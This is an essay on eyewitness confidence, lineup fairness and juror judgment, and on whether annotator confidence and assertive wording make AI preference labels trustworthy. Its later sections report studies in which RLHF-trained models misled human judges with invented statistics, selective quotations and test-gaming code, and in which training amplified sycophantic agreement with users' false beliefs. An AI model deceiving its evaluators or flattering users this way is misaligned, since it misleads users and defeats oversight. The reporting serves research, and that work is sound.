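Ayala and colleagues ran an experiment so similar to the Houston study that Wixted and Mickes could use it as a check. Ayala and colleagues had designed it to test whether the words witnesses use to justify a choice help show if the choice is right. The 6,230 online participants watched a crime from a simulated distance of 10, 60, 110, 160 or 210 feet. They then saw a six-person lineup, with or without the culprit, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Wixted and Mickes grouped the ratings into low (0–60), medium (70–80) and high (90–100).

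The table covers the 2,773 people who saw all six photographs together. About half of them had a culprit-present lineup.

| Confidence | Guilty suspects chosen | Innocent suspects chosen (estimated) | Suspect choices that were correct | All choices that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 262 | 65 | 80% | 33% |
| Medium | 219 | 20 | 92% | 57% |
| High | 414 | 9 | 98% | 86% |

The culprit-absent lineups contained six innocent people, and Ayala and colleagues had not made any of them the suspect. Wixted and Mickes therefore assumed that a suspect would have received one sixth of the choices. At high confidence, 52 people picked someone from a culprit-absent lineup, which gives about 9 (52/6) identifications of an innocent suspect.

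This assumes a perfectly fair lineup, and Fitzgerald and colleagues have found that the assumption makes confident choices look more accurate than they are. If witnesses had picked innocent suspects twice as often as they would in a fair lineup, accuracy would fall from 98% to 96% at high confidence and from 80% to 67% at low confidence.

The last column also counts choosing a filler as an error. A detective can use the 98% figure, because the police know the fillers are innocent and can discard any choice of one. When nobody knows in advance which options are wrong, the 86% figure is the better guide.

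### How many suspects are guilty to begin with?

If the police put only innocent people in lineups, every suspect a witness picked would be innocent, however sure the witness was. Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* that estimating how likely an identified suspect is to be guilty requires knowing the base rate, the share of lineups that contain a guilty suspect.

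In the laboratory study, people picked a guilty suspect with high confidence 414/9 = 46 times as often as an innocent one. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of guilt before the lineup gives the odds that a suspect identified with high confidence is guilty. At Houston's estimated base rate of 35%, the result is 46 × 35/65 = 24.8 to 1, or 96%. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

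| Suspects who are guilty | Correct at low confidence | Correct at medium confidence | Correct at high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| 35% | 68% | 85% | 96% |
| 10% | 31% | 55% | 84% |

A low base rate of guilty suspects reduces the accuracy of hesitant choices most, but at a base rate of 10% even a very sure witness is wrong about one time in six. Wixted and Wells regard the base rate as a system variable, because the police can raise it by requiring some evidence before they put a person in a lineup. But in a national survey, more than a third of US investigators thought they needed no evidence at all. In a study of 306 Northern California lineups in which the witness picked someone, the police had no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases.

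The base rate can change again between the lineup and the trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 confident identifications, of which 98% are correct. If all 200 innocent suspects insist on a trial and 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, 200 innocent people and 294 guilty people are tried. About 40% of the defendants are then innocent, although the witnesses were wrong only 2% of the time. Under other plausible assumptions, 96% of the identifications that reach trial are still correct. A jury therefore can't simply treat the 98% from a laboratory as the probability that the defendant is guilty.

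### When the witness had a poor view

A witness who saw the culprit from far away has a weaker memory, and so a lower d′. If d′ in the earlier example falls from 2 to 1 and the criteria stay the same, accuracy at high confidence drops from 98% to 91%. In 2018 Semmler and colleagues proposed that witnesses who know they had a poor view prevent much of this loss by adjusting their criteria, demanding a stronger match before they say they are sure.

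According to likelihood ratio theory, witnesses base their confidence on how much more often guilty suspects than innocent ones produce a match of a given strength. When d′, which measures how well memory separates the guilty from the innocent, is 2, a match of 2.5 is 20 times as common among guilty suspects. When d′ is 1, it takes a match of 3.5 to reach the same ratio. A witness who raises the criterion for high confidence to 3.5 is still right in 96% of high-confidence identifications, but makes them for only 0.6% of guilty suspects, instead of 31%. By the same logic, the criterion for picking anyone at all should fall from 1 to 0.5, which leads to more low-confidence mistakes.

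As the distance grew, participants in the Ayala study needed a stronger match to be highly confident but accepted a weaker one for a hesitant choice. A third of those who watched from 10 feet picked a suspect with high confidence, compared with fewer than 3% of those who watched from 210 feet. These confident choices remained very accurate until the longest distance, where 89% of the 33 were correct. Earlier experiments had found little or no loss of accuracy among highly confident witnesses after delays of up to nine months, or when the culprit carried a weapon.

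The critics' most striking result comes from an experiment that Lockamyeir and colleagues published in 2020. When people watched a crime from a simulated 20 metres, d′ was only 0.29, and just 63% of their high-confidence choices of a suspect were correct. Wixted and Mickes reply that there were only 19 such choices among 1,194 people, so a few careless participants could have changed the percentage substantially. They add that a real witness who saw almost nothing can decline to view a lineup, but these participants could not.

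The evidence is stronger than the number 19 suggests. That total includes about 12 guilty suspects and an estimated seven innocent ones. The estimate counts only one in six choices from culprit-absent lineups, so about 42 people must have confidently picked an innocent face. With seven innocent suspects, an accuracy of 95% would require 133 guilty ones, not 12. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although carelessness remains possible.

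Giacona and colleagues looked for the same problem in the Houston data. They found that 87% of high-confidence choices fell on a suspect rather than a filler when witnesses had had a good view, compared with 71% when they had had a poor one. In the laboratory study, Wixted and Mickes found a similar drop, from 88% at the two shortest distances to 73% at the next two. They knew who was guilty in that study, so they could also calculate the accuracy of the suspect choices, which was 98% at the shorter distances and 96% at the longer ones. So the witnesses with a poor view made more confident mistakes, but most of these were choices of fillers, which would not have sent anyone to prison.

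Part of the dispute is about what counts as accurate. The critics take the 2017 claim to mean at least 95% accuracy, so 89% contradicts it, whereas Wixted and Mickes stress that 89% is far above the 50% expected from guessing. At 89% accuracy, about one in nine of the people identified would be innocent, compared with one in 20 at 95%. Both sides accept that confidence must stop being reliable at some low level of d′, but nobody has established where. Confident mistakes are rare, but that is also little protection in an individual case, because a court that hears from a very sure witness doesn't see all the others who admitted they couldn't tell.

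### What the witness can't allow for

Likelihood ratio theory requires people to know when their memory is weak, and young children are often poor at this. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) had 842 children and 213 adults watch two men steal a woman's bags in virtual reality. The thieves were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each person then saw one lineup with a thief and one without, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale illustrated with emojis.

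Memory was poor in every group, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.66, and the longer view made no reliable difference. The adults seem to have noticed how little they remembered. They were "very sure" of only 3% of their answers to the culprit-present lineups, compared with 12% for children aged 9 to 13 and 30% for those aged 5 to 8. When children picked a suspect and were very sure, they were right about 56% of the time, or 70% for the older group alone. The adults chose a face with the highest confidence in eight of 426 lineups and were wrong every time, though that is too few choices to estimate a rate.

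Children's confident choices are more accurate when they have seen the culprit well. In a 2021 study by Winsor and colleagues, high-confidence choices of a suspect were 87% correct at ages 4 to 6, 91% at 7 to 9 and 97% at 10 to 17. So the poor results in virtual reality probably come from weak memories combined with a limited ability to judge them.

People may also misjudge how well they remember a face of another race. In *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?*, Töredi, Mansour and colleagues (2026) showed White and Asian participants short films of thefts. When White participants were more than 90% confident, their accuracy was probably between 95% and 99% for White culprits and between 82% and 93% for an Asian culprit. But the comparison used only one Asian face, because the lineup for the other Asian culprit was biased. A separate measure of overall calibration showed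 no difference. Dodson and Dobolyi had earlier found that highly confident choices were about equally accurate for same-race and other-race faces, and most of the identifications in Houston were also across races. The effect may be real, but it needs testing with many more faces.

An unfair lineup is a clearer danger because the witness cannot tell that it is unfair. The suspect looks more familiar than the fillers, and the witness mistakes that familiarity for memory. In the earlier example with d′ at 2, suppose that resemblance to the culprit raises innocent suspects' average match from 0 to 1. If witnesses keep the same criterion, accuracy at high confidence falls from 98% to 82%.

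Experiments show losses of about this size. Wetmore and colleagues compared fair lineups with ones in which the innocent suspect stood out. At the top of a seven-point confidence scale, accuracy was 100% in the fair lineups and 80% in the biased ones. Colloff and colleagues showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. Accuracy at high confidence was about 66% when only the suspect had the feature, and about 86% when everyone in the lineup had it or the researchers had hidden it. Wixted and Wells could not explain why accuracy in even Colloff's fair lineups fell short of the usual 95% or more, and they took this as a sign that researchers don't yet understand everything that makes confident witnesses accurate.

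Mickes, Clark and Gronlund argued in a commentary on the 2017 review that confidence can still indicate accuracy when conditions are not pristine. Knowing how confident the witness was may even be more useful to a jury than knowing whether the conditions were pristine, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. When the police suggestively show a witness only the suspect, for example, about 80% of highly confident identifications are still correct. That is much better than chance, but a jury that assumed 95% accuracy would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of four.

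The police can create an unfair lineup without meaning to. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault in Virginia that another man had committed. He became a suspect because he looked like a sketch made with the victim's help, and her identification was the only trial evidence linking him to the attack. A good sketch leads the police to people who resemble the culprit, guilty or not. If the fillers match only the victim's general description, the suspect will stand out. Wixted and Wells therefore recommend choosing fillers who also look like the sketch.

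## Does an annotator's confidence show which labels to trust?

An annotator's confidence might show a company which labels to trust, even though the company can't discard mistaken choices in a preference pair the way police discard a witness's choice of a filler, whom they know to be innocent. But annotators are often asked how much better the chosen answer is, not how sure they are of their choice.

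### Strength and certainty

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators six main options, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better". It left out a tie so that annotators would look for small differences. More than 6,400 people used the same six options for a larger data set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). These options record how large the difference between the answers is, not how certain the annotator is of having picked the right one.

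Suppose two recipes are identical except that one misspells "flour". An annotator can be certain that the other is slightly better. Now suppose two answers give different doses of a medicine for a child, and the annotator knows that one dose is dangerous. The safe answer is much better, but the annotator can only guess which it is.

If a form records only strength, it's unclear how the annotator should rate the second pair. They might tick "much better" because the stakes are high, or "slightly better" to show doubt. Meta's form for *Llama 2* (2023) combined a small difference with uncertainty in its lowest option, "negligibly better / unsure".

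The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two scores from how consistently people choose one response over the other, so it conflates consistency with how much the difference matters. If 99% of annotators prefer a correctly spelled recipe to a misspelled one, the gap is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. If they split evenly between a safe dose and a dangerous one, the gap is 0. A reward model trained on these choices alone would penalize the spelling mistake but not the dangerous dose.

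### Repeating a comparison after three days

If stronger preferences make more trustworthy labels, people should at least repeat those preferences when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. A model had written one reply with access to personal details about them and the other without. People could rate either reply "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same". Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their first answers.

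| First answer | Comparisons | Same reply preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| Much better | 46 | 34 (74%) |
| Both | 75 | 51 (68%) |

The strong preferences lasted more often, by 15 percentage points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 22 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because all the answers came from only ten people.

A repeat rate of 68% doesn't mean that people choose the reply they favour only 68% of the time. Suppose that each time they see a pair, they pick the favoured reply with probability p, regardless of what they picked before. They agree with themselves if they pick it twice, which has probability p², or pick the other reply twice, which has probability (1 − p)². Setting the total to 0.68 gives

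p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, so p = 0.80

because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The same calculation gives p = 0.71 for slight preferences and 0.85 for strong ones.

These values are approximate. Switching to "about the same" counted as disagreement, which lowers the rate of self-agreement, and people who remembered their first answer may have repeated it, which raises it. The calculation also assumes p is the same for every pair. People would still agree with themselves 68% of the time if they always chose the same reply in 36% of pairs and flipped a coin in the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.68).

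Carelessness could also produce a 68% repeat rate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models annotators who consider some items carefully and answer the rest at random. If careful answers never changed, annotators who were careful 60% of the time would be careful on both occasions for 36% of pairs. They would repeat their answers on all of those pairs and, by chance, on half of the rest, which gives 68%. It matters which explanation is right, because collecting more labels can average out careless answers but can't reveal a preference that people don't have.

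Even a perfect repeat rate would not show that the labels were right, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer will agree with themselves every time.

### Agreement with other annotators

Another test is whether confident annotators agree with each other. For *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators checked claims against source material and could say when they were unsure. Their agreement, measured by alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.68 for the 56% of claims about which nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 for the rest. An earlier study with a similar method found 0.55 and 0.21. So annotators seem to report doubt on the difficult items, although they can also agree on a mistake.

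A study of AI-generated music seems to show the same thing. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), 31 annotators judged 4,027 pairs of clips. For each pair, they chose the clip that followed the instructions better and the clip that was better as music, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. When the same clip won on both questions, average confidence was 3.67 for the instructions and 3.73 for the music. When different clips won, it was 3.17 and 3.31.

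But this agreement is between one annotator's answers to two questions. It suggests that people feel less sure when the criteria favor different options, but it doesn't show whether another annotator would agree with the confident choices. The guidelines also told annotators to base their confidence about the music on the gap in quality, so this rating partly measures the strength of their preference.

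People can hold strong and opposite views on questions of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, each labeled by four annotators. In 39% of pairs, annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one of them thought the difference was more than slight. A company that trusts every strong preference would accept contradictory labels for some of these pairs.

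Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared the two sources directly, also on MultiPref. They trained reward models to give larger score gaps to pairs with stronger preferences, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a set of questions with known better answers. When they took preference strength from each annotator's own rating, accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, too little to rule out chance. It rose by 3.0 points when they inferred strength from how many of the four annotators agreed. Inferring it from how quickly people answered did not help. Other people's choices therefore seem a better guide than an annotator's own rating, but a company has to pay for several labels on each pair to get them.

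### Confidence and known answers

Fewer studies compare annotators' confidence with answers known to be correct. *LOUC* (2023) did this for people deciding whether pairs of items matched. It subtracted each person's accuracy from their average confidence, so someone who was 80% confident on average and right 70% of the time was overconfident by 10 points. Some people were underconfident and others overconfident, and the most confident tended to be the most overconfident.

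Part of that last result is automatic, because if two people are equally accurate, the one who gives higher ratings must get the higher score. An average also can't show whether someone's ratings separate their right answers from their wrong ones. A person who says "70%" every time and is right 70% of the time scores a perfect 0, but their ratings are useless for choosing between labels. A company needs to know how often each annotator is right at each level of confidence, which is how the studies of witnesses now report accuracy.

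### Using the ratings in training

Developers can use ratings in training without reducing them to a plain choice. Let Δ be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(Δ). Ordinary training minimizes the loss −ln σ(Δ), which falls as Δ grows. The table shows four alternatives. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas and example values for the first three.

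| Method | Loss for one pair | Values, from strongest preference to weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | −q ln σ(Δ) − (1 − q) ln σ(−Δ) | q = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Weight | −w ln σ(Δ) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
| Margin | −ln σ(Δ − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Dropping weak pairs | −ln σ(Δ) for strong pairs, 0 for weak ones | |

A soft label replaces "A is better" with "A is better with probability q". The loss is then smallest when the reward gap is ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.94 when q is 0.95 and 0.62 when q is 0.65. Soft labels suit ratings of how certain the annotator is better than ratings of how much better A is, because an annotator can be certain of a slight preference.

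Soft labels can also count the same doubt twice. If 80% of annotators choose answer A, their disagreement already limits the gap learned in ordinary training to 1.39. If the developers also replace every label with a q of 0.85 for the chosen answer, A's average share becomes 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, and the gap shrinks to 0.90.

A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. If three annotators call A slightly better and one calls B much better, each side has a total weight of 3, and the reward model learns to score A and B equally. That may be right if B's supporter has noticed a serious fault in A, but it is wrong if that annotator uses "much better" for every preference.

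Adding a margin to the loss means that a stronger preference requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 gives the same loss as a gap of 0 in ordinary training. This is appropriate when the rating reflects how much better one answer is, but it can do harm when the annotator was guessing. If they guessed wrong about the child's medicine and ticked "much better", the margin pushes the dangerous answer's score far above the safe one's.

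Results so far don't clearly favour one method. Wang and colleagues' reward models scored 91.5% on the original RewardBench with ordinary training, 91.5% with margins and 92.7% with weights. For Llama 2, margins helped with pairs of answers that differed clearly, but larger margins hurt performance on pairs of similar answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin for its next model because it helped less as the company collected more data.

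In all these methods, the developers have to choose the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning them from the data, using a model much like the one for witnesses. The annotator's impression of the gap varies, and it must pass a higher threshold for each stronger rating. If the true gap is 1 and the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0, 1 and 2, the annotator will choose these ratings 23%, 23% and 27% of the time, and prefer the other answer the remaining 27%.

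The best version of this method came first in seven of twelve comparisons with soft labels, weights, margins and two variants of itself. Its accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84% to 81% at worst, even when the researchers shifted every training label by one level. But the method learns one set of thresholds for all annotators, so it can't correct for a single annotator who says "much better" too easily.

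### What close calls contribute

The simplest method is to drop pairs with weak preferences, and some evidence supports it. In Wang and colleagues' data, the second answer won 56% of the pairs with a slight overall preference and 52% of those with a stronger one. If position caused this, it affected close calls more, although better models may also have written more of the second answers. The researchers dropped the 22% of pairs in which annotators' ratings averaged about zero. In the study with personal details, the researchers were stricter and kept only the 291 of 673 preferences marked "much better".

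But a weak label still contains information. If people with a slight preference pick the favoured reply 71% of the time, as the repeat rate implied, a majority of five independent choices will pick it 85% of the time, the same rate as a single "much better" choice. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

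The pairs that remain may also mislead a reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) suggests that pairs with a large difference between the answers may contain simple patterns, which the model learns instead of what makes an answer good. For instance, if most of the clearly worse answers are rude or garbled, the model can do well by detecting rudeness and garbling. It will then be little help in choosing between two polite, fluent answers, a choice that matters more as language models improve.

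Dropping pairs also makes the data look more reliable than the annotators are. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.49 for all the ratings. It rose to 0.84 when they kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and removed pairs where even those differed widely, and to 0.88 when they removed the near-ties. Selecting ratings because they agree is bound to raise agreement, whether or not they are more accurate.

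### Calibrating each annotator

The rule for witnesses is to record confidence at once and before any feedback, and an annotation form can easily follow it. Once the form has saved the choice, the annotator would rate how sure they are and, separately, how much better the chosen answer is. It seems nobody has tested whether this timing makes annotators' ratings more accurate.

The company can then compare each person's confidence with their record on gold questions. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time when "very sure", and another only 75% of the time. If annotators make errors independently, the best weight for a vote on a factual question is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the vote is right. A "very sure" vote from the first annotator gets a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote three people who are each right 70% of the time (combined weight 2.54). A "very sure" vote from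 the second gets 1.10, so two of those people can outvote it.

Without calibration, the company would treat the two annotators alike. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (2017) analyses how to weight confident answers, but assumes that workers know how accurate they are and report it honestly. Gold questions let a company check that assumption.

Gold questions are expensive, however. If an annotator gets 80% of 50 gold questions right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and the company needs that many questions for each level of confidence. It can use fewer by starting from the average for all annotators. If "very sure" answers are right 80% of the time overall, the company could credit each new annotator with 20 imaginary "very sure" answers, 16 of them right. Someone who then gets 9 out of 10 real ones right has an estimated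 accuracy of 25/30, or 83%, instead of 90%.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability from the preference data itself, without gold questions. On MultiPref, it estimated that most annotators were reliable and gave less weight to the labels of a smaller group. This is cheaper than using gold questions, but it may treat annotators with unusual tastes as careless.

Calibration can also go out of date. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled attempts at social influence became 0.39 standard deviations more confident with practice. If their accuracy doesn't rise as fast, an early calibration will give their later labels too much weight. Gold questions can go out of date too. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the data company Scale AI hid questions on which several trusted annotators had agreed. As training changed the model's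 outputs, it became possible to tell the hidden questions from the real ones.

When annotators report their own tastes, a company can repeat some pairs instead of using gold questions, and see whether each person sticks to their strong preferences more than their slight ones. This would show whether the person uses the scale consistently, but it wouldn't justify giving more weight to people who report strong preferences. On factual questions, a company that hasn't yet calibrated its annotators can still send the items they're unsure about to a second person.

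## Why do confident answers win approval?

When annotators judge a factual answer that they can't easily check, they are more like jurors than witnesses. The model's answer is the testimony, and they have to decide whether to believe it and how much weight to give to how sure the model sounds. Psychologists have run many experiments on what sways jurors, and a witness's confidence often influences them more than the conditions that affect the witness's accuracy.

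### What jurors notice and what they use

*Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes several experiments that used a filmed trial. The defendant was charged with robbing a liquor store, and the main evidence against him was that the clerk had picked him out of a lineup. The researchers made 64 versions of the film, varying ten details of the testimony. In some versions the robber had worn a cap that hid his hair, the lineup took place after fourteen days instead of two, or the other people in the lineup looked nothing like him. The clerk said she was 80% sure in some versions and 100% sure in others.

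Each of 450 people watched one version and gave a verdict. When the clerk was 100% sure, 51% of them voted to convict, compared with 37% when she was 80% sure. None of the other nine details had a significant effect on verdicts, even though people recalled the witnessing conditions with over 90% accuracy and both lawyers had stressed them in their closing speeches. *Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Identification Evidence* (1990) reports negligible differences between the 321 students and 129 experienced jurors in the sample.

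The jurors apparently weren't relying on the clerk to have allowed for the cap and the delay when she said how sure she was. Penrod and Cutler tested this by asking how likely an average person would be to identify the robber correctly in the same circumstances. The clerk's confidence didn't affect the answers, nor should it have. But the circumstances didn't affect them either, as they should have if the jurors had simply been leaving them for the clerk to weigh.

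A witness's confidence is good evidence of accuracy at a properly run first lineup, but the jurors needed to consider the conditions to know how much weight to give the clerk's confidence.

### Experts, judges and cross-examination

Cross-examination, which is supposed to expose weak identifications, didn't help people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones in the experiment on police praise described earlier. Penrod and Cutler report more success with expert testimony. In one experiment, 538 students saw versions of the same trial with either good or poor witnessing conditions, and most also heard a psychologist explain how such conditions affect memory.

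Even without the psychologist, the students knew that a disguise or a biased instruction makes mistakes more likely, but they didn't use this knowledge. Their verdicts differed by only 0.20 standard deviations between good and poor conditions. The gap grew to 0.94 when the psychologist described the effects in words, but fell to 0.08 when he added percentages from experiments, and nobody has clearly explained why. The testimony could also lead students to overcorrect. The psychologist had said that confidence is only weakly related to accuracy, and students who heard the version without percentages convicted somewhat less often when the clerk was more confident.

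A further experiment with 290 students compared several kinds of advice.

| Advice to the jury | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Opposing experts for the defence and the prosecution | 42% |
| Expert appointed by the court | 30% |

The court's expert gave the same testimony as a defence expert, but it made students doubt the clerk whether the conditions were good or poor. In the terms used for witnesses, the students' response criterion rose but their discriminability did not. Only the opposing experts made students significantly more sensitive to the conditions. A standard instruction from the judge, listing thirteen things to consider, did not help. One of the thirteen was the witness's confidence. Töredi and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court also accepts confidence as a sign of accuracy.

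Jurors notice some lineup faults without help. Devenport, Stinson and colleagues (2002) showed 800 people a trial that described how the police had run the lineup. The participants noticed when the fillers were badly chosen, but hardly reacted to biased instructions or biased presentation of the photographs. It is probably easier for a juror to picture a suspect who stands out than to picture the effect of a sentence missing from the instructions.

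### Errors in an assertive answer

An annotator judging a model's answer may also notice its tone more readily than its errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers carefully checked about 60 answers of each kind themselves to estimate the true error rates.

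| Tone the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, even though those answers had the most. Even if every error they reported was real, they caught 57% of the faulty answers in the cautious group (7.1/12.5) and only 9% in the authoritative group (2.2/24.6). These percentages are rough because the researchers' own samples were small and the researchers knew what the study was about. But the gap is large, and it is in the direction the experiments with jurors would suggest.

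Crowdworkers also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a question with the answer to a different one. The swapped answers were irrelevant but no less factual, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them.

When other crowdworkers rated the answers for overall quality, the more assertive answers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

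### How much a confident phrase is worth

Confident wording would be a fair reason to trust a model if the model were right more often when it used it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and add a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" to each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used a strong phrase, and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models were no more accurate. The models might have used such phrases more meaningfully if they hadn't been told to include one.

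The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and gave them hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants saw only the opening words of a model's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The last row of the table is the product of the first two rows, an estimate of how often someone would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong.

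| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded answer | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The estimate assumes that people trust wrong answers as often as right ones. That was true by design here, since the opening words didn't reveal the answer, but someone who reads the whole response may spot a mistake. The error rates also came from a different set of questions.

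GPT-4o hedged most often in Japanese, but people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so the hedges were less effective as warnings. Rathi and colleagues also point out that people rely on answers with no phrase about certainty even more than on strongly worded ones. Removing expressions of certainty from a model's answers would therefore not make people check them.

### When a model trains on approval

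So far, the assertive tone has come from the researchers' instructions. A model may also learn during training to be convincing, if convincing answers earn higher scores. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models before and after such training, without asking them to mislead anyone.

In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on visitors' votes on Arena, and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, the model wrote programs. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model for this task, so they imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, people tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program,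 so the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions in each task. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

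| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

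The models became barely more accurate in any of the three cases. A company that looked only at approval would have thought the models had improved. With one of the reward models, people were wrong on 58.5% of the questions, when guessing at random between the two options would have made them wrong on about 50%.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes on answers from the model both before and after it was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on whether the answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem seems to lie in what the training rewarded.

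The original question-answering model's errors were often easy to spot, for example because it started arguing for one answer and ended with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58%, yet the evaluators' own tests found faults only in the original model's program.

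These models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than those people use in 2026, so the exact figures don't describe current systems. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find.

### How a small preference grows

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model affirms a user's false or unwise belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how training can turn a slight preference for such answers into a strong tendency to give them.

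Suppose that users state a false belief, and the model agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Annotators slightly prefer agreement, choosing the agreeing answer 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then scores agreeing answers higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, the effect of training is

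odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × score gap)

where β measures how strongly the developers push the model towards high scores. When β is low, a penalty for drifting away from the original model holds it back. The odds before training are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

| β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
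| 20 | 93% |

The annotators' preference is 55% in every row, and more labels would not change it. The share also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it had agreed in only 0.1% of its answers, the share at β = 10 would be 0.7%.

In practice, answers of each kind get a range of scores, so the kind that wins more often isn't always the kind that training favors. Suppose that in 90% of comparisons, the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of beating the correcting one. In the other 10%, the correction is outstanding and the agreeing answer has only a 1% chance. Agreeing answers still win 54% of all comparisons. But their average score minus that of correcting answers is 0.9 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09, so gentle training would make the model agree less. Under stronger training, the highest-scoring answers matter most, and a few agreeing answers with very high scores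 could reverse the result.

Shapira and colleagues measured whether public reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's false belief or for correcting it. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest. So training on human preferences often reduces sycophancy but increases it on a large minority of questions.

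### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

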